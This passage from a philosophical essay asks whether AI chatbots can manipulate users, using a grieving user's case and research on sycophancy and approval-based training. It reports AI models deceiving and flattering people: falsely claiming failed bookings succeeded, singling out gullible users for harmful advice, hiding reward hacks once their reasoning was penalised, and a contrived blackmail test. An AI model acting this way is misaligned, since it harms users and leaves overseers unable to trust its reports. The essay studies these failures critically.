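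A system that met both conditions would satisfy only some of the original reasons for requiring an intention. A functional intention distinguishes manipulation from luck quite well. It also gives Maya some grounds for feeling used, because the system exploited her reactions to get a result. But it doesn't make the system a suitable target for blame, so anyone who requires intention mainly to assign blame still has to look to the company.

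### Testing for an aim

Researchers cannot directly observe what a language model is trying to maximise, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this test gives the same results as their main definition if the system always chooses the best action, however its circumstances change, and switches actions only when it gains by switching.

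The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests it gave its first answer to get him to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped once the user said "banana".

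Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

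Reply C raises a similar problem. If Maya's message said she was staying up for another hour, the plea would almost certainly disappear, but a model that was merely imitating love stories would drop it too, because people don't beg someone to stay who isn't leaving. A more informative test would have her say good night and add that pleading only makes her close the app faster. If the system then switched to a cliffhanger, and to something else when that failed, we would have much better evidence that it was trying to keep her there, just as GPT-4's persistence after "apple" showed what its goal was.

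What the training rewarded is also useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the right as before. It had apparently learned to aim for the end of the level. A model trained to lengthen conversations might likewise acquire a different aim, such as sounding affectionate, that usually lengthens them too.

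### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning looks like more direct evidence. If the reasoning behind Reply C included "She is about to leave, so I should make her feel guilty", few people would doubt that the plea had a purpose. Even then, the model might be playing a character who thinks that way.

Drawing conclusions from reasoning that mentions no such purpose is riskier. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Google looked at how this affected the model's openness about reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%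 over the course of training, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's reasoning hidden. The model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the reasoning less candid. It was a small run that Google didn't use for any product, and it concerned shortcuts in tasks, so we can't infer from the figures how often a chatbot would conceal an attempt to keep someone talking. The reasoning remained informative, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end.

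But a company could easily cause the same problem with emotional support. Suppose its reviewers find reasoning about keeping lonely users online, and the company trains the model not to write such things. The reasoning might then contain only concern for Maya while the pleas continued. An investigator using a model's reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know whether the company has ever penalised that reasoning, and should check it against what the model does when users try to leave.

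## The case that a system can manipulate when nobody intends it

If manipulation requires an intention, a model that runs on someone's own computer and pleads with her isn't manipulating her unless it has an aim of its own. Several philosophers reject this requirement. Some define manipulation only by what an influence does to a person. Others also consider why the influence occurs, but don't require the explanation to involve anyone's intentions.

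### Manipulation without a manipulator

Allen Wood holds that there can be "manipulation without a manipulator". His examples are advertising and markets, which can steer people's choices although nobody planned the effect on any particular person. Harrison (2015), in a review of the 2014 essay collection *Manipulation*, traces the claim to Wood's focus on the victim. For Wood, coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, while manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. Both definitions describe a loss of freedom without specifying who caused it. Harrison compares this to a tree falling on someone, who is equally stuck whether the wind blew it over or somebody pushed it.

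Marcia Baron replies that people do the manipulating in Wood's examples, since somebody designs the advert and somebody pays for it because it sells. She adds that "force" is a more natural word for coercion without a coercer. Harrison supports her by arguing that a barking dog that makes someone cross the road may limit his freedom as much as a person who threatens him, but only the person takes away some of his dignity.

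Baron's reply works well for an advert, which has an author, but less well for a price that results from thousands of separate sales. It is also less clear that a price manipulates anyone. The trained version of Reply C, like the price, has no author.

Wood (2016) gives a better example in *Propaganda and Democracy*, which endorses Jason Stanley's view that people can create and spread propaganda without realising it and without being dishonest. The propaganda may even be true, as when people notice and repeat only the anecdotes that support a stereotype. Wood thinks such ideas are widespread because an unjust society needs them for its stability and its members need them to keep their sense of who they are. He is now explaining why the influence exists, as well as what it does to its victims. He attributes its existence to its effect on people, although no conspirator planned that effect.

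### The stranger at dinner and the streak of mud

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson developed an account of this second kind in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), a chapter they summarised for Cardiff University. They explain that few philosophers have tried to define manipulation without requiring intention, because an account based only on influence seems to classify far too many things as manipulation.

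In their example, Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank heavily. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very much like his ex, and he suddenly longs to get drunk and relive the early excitement of the relationship. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him anything to deliberate about, but hasn't manipulated him.

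Suppose Jane arrives at a meeting with a streak of mud on her cheek that she hasn't noticed. It distracts a colleague so much that he agrees to her proposal without thinking it through. The mud interfered with his reasoning, but neither Jane nor the mud manipulated him.

One way to exclude these cases is to keep Wood's focus on the victim and add a moral condition. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulating someone from having been manipulated, and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his rage would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Iago turned out to be a robot, what happened to Othello would be just as bad. The stranger did Daniel no injustice, so by this definition Daniel's longing isn't manipulated.

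Under this definition, Maya can complain that Reply C manipulated her before anyone has settled whether the assistant is an agent. But she would have to show that the plea was an injustice. In Othello's case, Klenk finds the injustice in Iago's manipulative behaviour, which is what we are trying to identify in a chatbot.

### The explanatory condition

Pepp and colleagues solve the problem with a condition about causes. On their account, a feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if both of these are true:

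- It tends to influence other people's behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
- That tendency is part of the reason why the feature or behaviour is present.

The second requirement is the explanatory condition. They illustrate it with an imaginary engineer at Instagram, who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some viewers keep watching because they sympathise with the videos, others because they find them repulsive but engrossing. The engineer never expected this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. Daniel's reaction, by contrast, doesn't explain why the stranger's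 face looks as it does.

Jane's mud can meet the condition if we change the story. Suppose her proposals do better on days when she comes straight from the garden. She doesn't notice the connection, but she gradually stops washing her face before meetings. The mud is there partly because it distracts people. Jane has no plan, and perhaps not even an unconscious aim, but her appearance has adapted to its effect on her colleagues. Training can similarly adapt a chatbot's replies to their effect on users.

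The condition allows for other causes, as long as the tendency is part of the explanation. It also concerns what a behaviour tends to do, so a reply that upsets one user for reasons particular to her doesn't have the relevant tendency, however badly it affects her.

### Applying the condition to Maya's replies

To apply the account to a reply, we have to establish how the reply tends to influence people, decide whether that influence is of a bad kind, and ask whether the reply would have been as likely if it didn't have that influence.

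Reply C tends to keep people in a conversation they have decided to leave by making them uncomfortable about leaving. Let us assume for now that this influence is bad. In the scripted history, the company wrote the plea because it has this effect, so the condition holds. It also holds in the trained history if training rewarded long conversations, even if nobody at the company knows it. In that case, the adjustments made pleas more likely because pleas kept people talking.

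The answer is less certain if training rewarded good ratings. If people rate the plea highly only because they find it sweet, keeping Maya awake is a by-product, as it was on Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. But if they rate it highly because it made them stay and feel needed, its effect on their decision helps explain the plea. An investigator would have to find out why the raters liked it.

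Reply B raises a similar question. Many people would rate "You did nothing wrong" highly because they believed it and felt relieved. If the reply gets high ratings by producing this unsupported belief, the tendency to produce such beliefs helps explain why the assistant writes this way. If raters merely liked short sentences, that tendency isn't part of the explanation.

Reply A may also be there because of its effect on people, in both the scripted and the trained history. Maya feels a little calmer and considers whether to talk or sleep. That isn't a bad influence, so Reply A isn't manipulation even if it meets the explanatory condition.

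In the chance history, Maya may still lose an hour's sleep because of Reply C, and she may still deserve an apology. But none of the replies appeared because of the effect such words have on users, so the plea is like the stranger's face.

The condition also lets us tell manipulation from an honest mistake without asking what anyone believed, which was not possible on the trickery account under an objective standard.

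### A plea copied from novels

In the chance history, training on user approval never favoured pleas, and the assistant learned "Please don't go" from novels and private messages. People write such things partly because pleas make others stay. If pleading had never worked on anyone, the training text would contain fewer pleas and the assistant would be less likely to produce one. The effect of pleas on people therefore helps explain Reply C, even though nobody selected the reply for its effect on users.

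If such a remote connection is enough, the condition excludes very little. A parrot that learned "don't go" from a lonely owner would meet it. The stranger at Daniel's dinner might too, because evolution may have favoured some features of human faces for their effect on other people.

On a narrower reading, the only question is whether the process that gave this system its behaviour responds to the behaviour's effect on people. Copying novels doesn't, because a model learns from a plea that fails in the story as readily as from one that works. Training on session length does, because it strengthens the replies that keep people in the conversation. If users stopped reacting to pleas, a system still being trained on session length would eventually stop pleading, while one that had only copied novels would continue.

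The narrower reading is better because it preserves the contrast with the stranger, which was the point of the condition. On this reading, the assistant doesn't manipulate Maya when it repeats a plea it has copied, although the person who first wrote it may well have been manipulating somebody.

Real assistants' behavior comes from both copying and selection. A model might learn to plead from novels, and later training might make pleas more common, make them rarer or leave them alone. Pleas might therefore persist because training didn't remove them, rather than because they work. Applying the condition to a real product requires evidence about its training as well as its conversations.

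### Which influences are bad

Plenty of harmless behaviour meets the explanatory condition. Babies cry partly because crying brings adults to them. A teacher keeps using an example because it helps pupils understand. An assistant may learn to write clear answers because people like them. The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so it has to be combined with an account of what makes influence bad.

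Pepp and colleagues' phrase "bypass their rational decision-making process" has the same problems as the bypassing account, whether read strictly or loosely. But they present bypassing as only one example of influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. This leaves room for Barnhill's standard, that falling short typically or probably isn't in the person's own interest. Barnhill doesn't take a side on whether manipulation must be intentional. According to Harrison, she thinks the answer depends on whom you ask, so her standard can be combined with Pepp and colleagues' account.

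In one of her cases, which is close to emotional support, a nurse flirts with a patient to get him to take his medicine. The medicine is good for him, but, as Harrison explains, it isn't in his interest to be someone who takes it only when a nurse flirts with him. On the combined account, an assistant that learned to flirt with users until they went to bed would be manipulating them, even if they slept better. Reply A, by contrast, mentions sleep openly and leaves the choice to Maya.

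Barnhill sets aside manipulation that changes someone's circumstances so that her best response is the one the manipulator wanted. A chatbot could easily use this kind of manipulation. For example, an app that deletes a conversation when the user leaves gives her a good reason to stay. Reply C can also work without Maya making a mistake. Explaining these cases requires the pressure account, which can be combined with the explanatory condition just as well. If unjustified pressure is bad influence, then a plea that training selected because it exerts such pressure is manipulation.

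### Three ways to understand the complaint

When people say that an algorithm manipulated them, we can understand the complaint in three ways. The word "manipulation", in its current use, may already apply to machines. People may be speaking loosely, either about influence that resembles manipulation or about the engineers behind the algorithm. Or the current concept may not fit machines, in which case we could revise it to suit our purposes. Pepp and colleagues favour revising it.

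Ordinary usage gives the first option some support, since people readily complain about manipulative algorithms. But most philosophers who have studied the word think it implies intention, and surveys may not settle the matter. Klenk cites research by Osman and Bechlivanidis showing that people's judgments about the impact and seriousness of manipulation vary with context. If the second option means that the engineer is the real manipulator, it fails to explain the Instagram case, because the engineer never tried to get anyone to watch those videos.

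Pepp and colleagues favor revision because they want to prevent the harm that such algorithms do to people's autonomy and well-being, and to know who is responsible for it. If the algorithm itself can be the manipulator, finding an engineer with bad intentions is no longer important. The company has to take precautions before it releases the algorithm, much as the owner of a strong dog has to before taking it to a playground.

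The revised concept also works well for questions of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often mention manipulation because many people think it undermines consent. Suppose Maya agrees to a paid subscription after a plea that training selected for its effect. Whether her agreement is valid shouldn't depend on whether an employee had foreseen the plea, because her choice and the training process that led to it are the same either way.

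Klenk describes a narrow and a broader way to judge a definition of manipulation. A definition passes the narrow test if it covers every case of manipulation and nothing else. The broader test also considers the consequences of using the definition. For example, a designer who thinks manipulation is hidden influence will add labels, while one who thinks it can be open pressure will look at what happens when users try to leave. Klenk doesn't decide how much weight the consequences should have. But he argues that when no human is left between the system and the user, and it is doubtful that the system has intentions, there is reason to prefer a definition that doesn't mention intention.

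Manipulation has no accepted definition, which makes the concept easier to revise. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that philosophy still lacks a wide theory of manipulation. But people can use a word competently without being able to define it, so not every revision is acceptable. Klenk also warns against letting popular opinion decide what counts as manipulation. If it did, a chatbot's guilt trips would stop being manipulative once it convinced its users that guilt trips are legitimate persuasion.

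Massimo Renzo's 2025 account suggests a serious objection. If manipulation is bad because someone imposes his ends on another person, a concept that doesn't require intent could keep the condemnation but drop the fact that justified it. Harrison's point about the dog is similar. The revised concept loses something here, because Maya has no one to resent if the company neither wanted nor knew about the plea. But she still has a complaint that Daniel doesn't have against the stranger, because somebody set up a process that used the reactions of people like her to find words that would keep them engaged, whether or not that was good for them. That seems close enough to manipulation to be called manipulation, as long as calling it that doesn't by itself settle who is to blame.

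### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the requirement of intention in a different way. The paper defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal, where the choice of means is not explained by the purpose of showing the target why she has reason to do, believe, want or feel something. Requiring a goal excludes accidents such as the stranger's face.

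An older version required intention in both parts. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk says that a manipulator intends someone to behave in a certain way but doesn't try to show that person reasons for doing so. He called this "carelessness", but "indifference" is more accurate, because "carelessness" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. For example, a fraudster who pretends to be someone's child in trouble wants money, and would tell the truth if that worked as easily.

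In the functional version, a goal can be what something is for, regardless of what anyone intended. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers. Klenk applies this even where someone did have a plan. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said that its makers had asked how they could consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. But the link between that ambition and what holds a particular user's attention at a given moment is weak, and it is easier to establish what the design does and why it is there.

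Some common business software shows visitors several versions of a web page, measures which sells most, and installs the winner automatically. The winning page may trick or tire people into buying, though the shop owner never meant to trick anyone and may not have looked at it. If manipulation requires an intention to trick, nobody manipulated the customers. On the indifference view, this is manipulation, because the software chose the page for its sales, without regard to whether it showed customers good reasons to buy.

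The view also explains why the wording of a reply is poor evidence of manipulation. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Klenk therefore doubts that a program could reliably detect manipulation by scanning text for certain phrases.

On this view, Reply C is clearly manipulation if training selected it to prolong conversations. Reply B is too if training selected it because people liked it, since the evidence about Maya's ex had no influence on the choice. Developers do train assistants on people's approval. Klenk's statement in early 2024 that chatbots like ChatGPT did not yet adjust their output towards goals other than predicting text is therefore no longer a reason to treat such cases as hypothetical.

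### Whether ordinary comfort is manipulation

A problem with the indifference view is that it seems to imply that almost all emotional support is manipulation. When Maya's friend says "I'm sorry", strokes her hair or makes her tea, the friend wants her to feel better and picks whatever is likely to help. None of these acts has the function of revealing reasons, so the view seems to imply that the friend is manipulating her.

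One of Klenk's early examples strengthens the worry. A mother promises her son chocolate the next day if he goes to bed now. Klenk counts this as manipulation and thinks this is intuitively correct. But the mother hides nothing, and if she keeps her promise, the boy has a real reason to go to bed. If her promise is manipulation, then singing him a lullaby would seem to be manipulation too.

Klenk could answer that the objection defines "reasons" too narrowly. His definition covers reasons for emotions as well as actions, and Wood similarly calls emotions an essential part of our rational capacities. "Two weeks is not long, and it makes sense that this still hurts" shows Maya that her grief fits her situation. This answer works for that sentence, but not for "I'm sorry", a gentle tone or a cup of tea, which soothe people without showing them anything about their situation.

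He could also deny that comfort is aimed at influence. A friend who says "I'm sorry" may simply be expressing sympathy or keeping Maya company, with no goal for her feelings. That is often true of friends, and it may be the most natural defence of them, but it doesn't carry over to an assistant. If training made "I'm sorry" more likely because people responded well to it, the phrase's function is to affect them. The defence would therefore clear the friend of manipulation but not the assistant, even though both said the same words.

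Comfort might instead help Maya weigh reasons by calming her enough to think clearly. Some comfort works this way, and a good counsellor may choose it for that purpose. But a nurse who holds a dying man's hand wants him to be less afraid, and that is enough to justify what she does, even though she isn't trying to help him deliberate.

Klenk could instead accept the conclusion and say that comfort is permissible manipulation. He leaves room for this, since he thinks manipulation may be wrong only pro tanto and that good effects might outweigh it. This answer is consistent, but even a pro tanto wrong needs a justification, and the nurse doesn't owe anyone a justification for holding a frightened man's hand. Klenk also worries that his view might make all generative AI manipulative, which he says would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. Accepting that all comfort is manipulation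 would blur that line in the same way.

The best answer changes the definition slightly. Klenk describes YouTube's recommendations as "unconstrained" in how they pursue their goal. A kind friend is constrained, because although she doesn't say "I'm sorry" in order to reveal reasons, she wouldn't soothe Maya with a lie about her ex or calm a fear that Maya ought to have. We could say that an influence is manipulative if whatever selected it would have done so whether or not it obscured the person's reasons or worked against them. Comfort then doesn't have to reveal reasons, as long as whoever or whatever offers it would have held back if it had been misleading or harmful. The nurse and the lullaby both easily meet this condition.

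This keeps the idea that indifference is what makes the fraudster and the shop's software objectionable. It gives up Klenk's claim that good influence must be there to reveal reasons, but that claim seems worth giving up because accepting it would mean condemning a lot of decent behaviour.

### Reply A on both accounts

The two accounts agree about Reply C and mostly agree about Reply B, so Reply A is the best place to compare them. The table gives the verdicts for the trained history.

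| Account | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory condition with Barnhill's standard | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if people approved because they believed it | Manipulation, if training rewarded staying |
| Indifference view as Klenk states it | Manipulation, except where it shows Maya that her grief makes sense | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Indifference view with a constraint | Depends on what else the training would have rewarded | Manipulation | Manipulation |

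On Pepp and colleagues' account, Reply A is not manipulative because its influence on Maya is harmless, whatever explains it. Klenk's view, as he states it, counts against the reply because people's approval explains it, even if the reply is harmless. His verdict is hard to accept as a judgment of what happened to Maya, who received a true sentence, some sympathy and a free choice.

On the constrained version, whether Reply A is manipulation depends on the training that produced it. Suppose that training would have produced Reply B instead if people had liked Reply B a little more. Reply A would then resemble the good advice in Gorin's Trust Me case, where the man helps an acquaintance only because it suits his plan, and Maya would have been lucky to get it. If the training also penalised unsupported reassurance, the same words would come from a process that responds to whether they mislead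 her, and they would not be manipulation.

The explanatory condition works better for judging a single message, since it seems odd to say that a harmless and accurate reply manipulated someone. The indifference view is more useful for judging a whole system, because a system whose comforting replies are accurate only when the truth happens to be comforting will sooner or later mislead someone.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons to the user. A difference is a sign of indifference. In Maya's case, the test flags the plea and the claim about her ex, but it also flags "I'm sorry", and it misses a system that writes the right thing for the wrong reason. A better test varies the facts. In one conversation, a user is afraid because her partner was short with her on the phone. In a second,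 another user is just as afraid because her partner has threatened her. If the assistant soothes both women in the same words, its comfort doesn't depend on whether they have reason to be afraid.

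## How training on user approval can produce manipulation

According to the explanatory condition, the trained version of Reply C manipulates Maya only if training made pleas more likely because of their effect on people. Simulations and live experiments show that training on user approval can favour replies for their effect on users, but it is much harder to show that this happened in a particular product.

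### From ratings to habits

Post-training makes a model more likely to give replies that score well, and users' approval can be just one part of the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People can't rate every reply a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings.

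If Maya gives a thumbs-up because she feels sorry for the assistant, it counts as much as one for good advice, since the rating doesn't record why she gave it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which each reply's new probability depends on its old probability and its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

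The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose 1% of the assistant's farewells are clingy, like Reply C, and the rest are plain goodbyes. Users approve of 60% of the plain goodbyes and 65% of the clingy ones, so the scores are 0.60 and 0.65. If β is 2, each round of training multiplies the odds of a clingy farewell by e^(2 × 0.05), or about 1.105.

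| Rounds of training | Share of farewells that cling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 75 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

After 46 rounds of training, farewells that plead with the user to stay become more common than plain ones, even though users only slightly prefer them and nobody at the company asked for them. The example assumes that each round starts with the model from the previous round. Real training doesn't have to go this far, because developers can keep a model close to a fixed starting point, and other reward signals may penalize pleading.

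If the company subtracted 0.05 from the score of every clinging farewell, the share of these farewells would stay at 1% instead of growing. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a penalty of this kind prevents sycophancy from increasing while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. But the replies to penalise are hard to recognise, because agreement can be implicit. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

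Shapira and colleagues also tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Training on approval therefore doesn't always increase flattery, because the reward models scored corrections higher on most of these questions.

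Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Maya would be in that position if she rated a verdict on her own relationship.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

Carroll and colleagues explain the incentive to influence users with a causal influence diagram. This is a drawing that connects a system's decisions to the score it is trained to increase, by way of the things its decisions affect. For Maya's assistant, the relevant part looks like this:

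reply → Maya's beliefs and feelings → her rating, or how long she stays → score

A system has an incentive to influence anything that its decisions affect and that in turn affects its score. The assistant's replies affect Maya's beliefs and feelings, which affect the score she gives, so the assistant has an incentive to influence them. If a fact-checker scored the replies instead, they would still affect Maya, but the score would depend on the fact-checker's verdict, so the assistant would gain nothing by affecting her.

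The way developers set up training can create an incentive that the model may never act on. The model might have too little data, training or capacity, or it might settle on another way of scoring well. In the numerical example, the incentive to plead is the same in the first round as in the hundredth, but the model hardly acts on it at first. A diagram of the training is therefore not enough to show that the explanatory condition holds. We also need evidence that the model's behaviour changed in response to the incentive.

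An incentive to influence people isn't necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for ordering maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. Reply A also earns its score by affecting Maya's feelings. Developers could remove that incentive by training the assistant as if its replies had no effect on her mood, but this might remove the comforting replies along with the pleas. For emotional support, it makes more sense to keep training the assistant to affect users' feelings, but change what earns a high score.

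The period over which the company measures success also matters. Scoring a single reply rewards only what works immediately, while scoring a month's use could reward making someone dependent. Carroll and colleagues add that a company can create long-term incentives without meaning to. If it repeatedly retrains a system on short-term scores and keeps the versions that perform best commercially, it may favour strategies that the training never rewarded directly.

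### Imitation as a second route

Ratings can only favour replies that the model sometimes writes, so users could not reward pleading if the model never pleaded. The 1% in the example probably comes from the human text that the model first learned to imitate. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation is hard to filter out of such text because it can be subtle.

Developers also often train a new model on replies written by an existing one, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two traits of Google's Gemini largely to its teacher: confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data didn't remove the traits, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did.

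A new assistant could therefore inherit pleas from an older one that developers had rewarded for longer sessions, even if they never rewarded the new one for this. The new assistant only copies the pleas, as a model might copy them from a novel. But the older assistant had them because they kept users online, and the company built the new assistant from it. It seems right to count the older assistant's training as part of the explanation, because otherwise a company could make manipulation count as mere imitation by copying its model once.

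### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to manipulate people to get good ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used four kinds of task. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

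| Task | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish and sometimes give practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
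| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters, showed similar increases.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement of harmful wishes. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, it responded differently to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except that one was gullible and the other independent. The result held even when the model wasn't told that anyone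 was gullible.

Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain this because it applies separately to each message, including any background information that comes with it. If a model can tell two groups of users apart, a reply that the larger group would dislike can still become common in conversations with a smaller group that rewards it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

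Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem, as the trained models often scored about the same as the original. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the scores without fixing what the model did in therapy-style conversations. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a company looking for stated bad motives would have found very few.

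These experiments show that if some users reward manipulation, training can teach a model to manipulate them. They don't show how many real people reward it. The researchers wrote the instructions that set what the simulated users liked, and they acknowledge that the task about risky actions was unrealistic. Simulated users also can't be harmed or come to regret a decision. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show what a model might learn to do over months.

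### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

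The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

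The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of those used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval therefore favoured the flattering model twice, first by shaping its replies and then by leading the company to release it. A trial that measures approval can't detect when a model has become too good at winning it. Carroll and colleagues have a similar worry about companies that keep whichever version performs best.

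Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

The episode is good evidence that a company can produce this behaviour without wanting it. OpenAI's specification for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

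### An experiment on real users

Researchers at Meta came closer to isolating the effect of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues measured approval by the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Then they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

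| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, and the number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The aggressive version also began saying goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!", then did the same when they typed more.

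These farewells ended conversations, which is the opposite of what Reply C does. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Reply A ends with a question, so this training might have made replies like it less common. Rewarding approval and rewarding session length can push a chatbot in opposite directions, though both are often called "engagement". We need to know which one the company rewarded before we blame training for a plea.

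The farewells also raise a problem for the explanatory condition. In Meta's records, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, but users often add a heart when they are about to leave. Training may therefore have made "bye" more common because it accompanied approval, not because it caused any. A plea could become more common for the same kind of reason, and then its influence on users wouldn't explain why the chatbot used it.

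### Learning what the grader wants

In these experiments, a model could earn approval without recognizing that it was being scored. Researchers have recently examined whether models also learn to aim at the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

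The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is:

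*R*(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants it, grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers didn't tell the model directly what its grader wanted, because it might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

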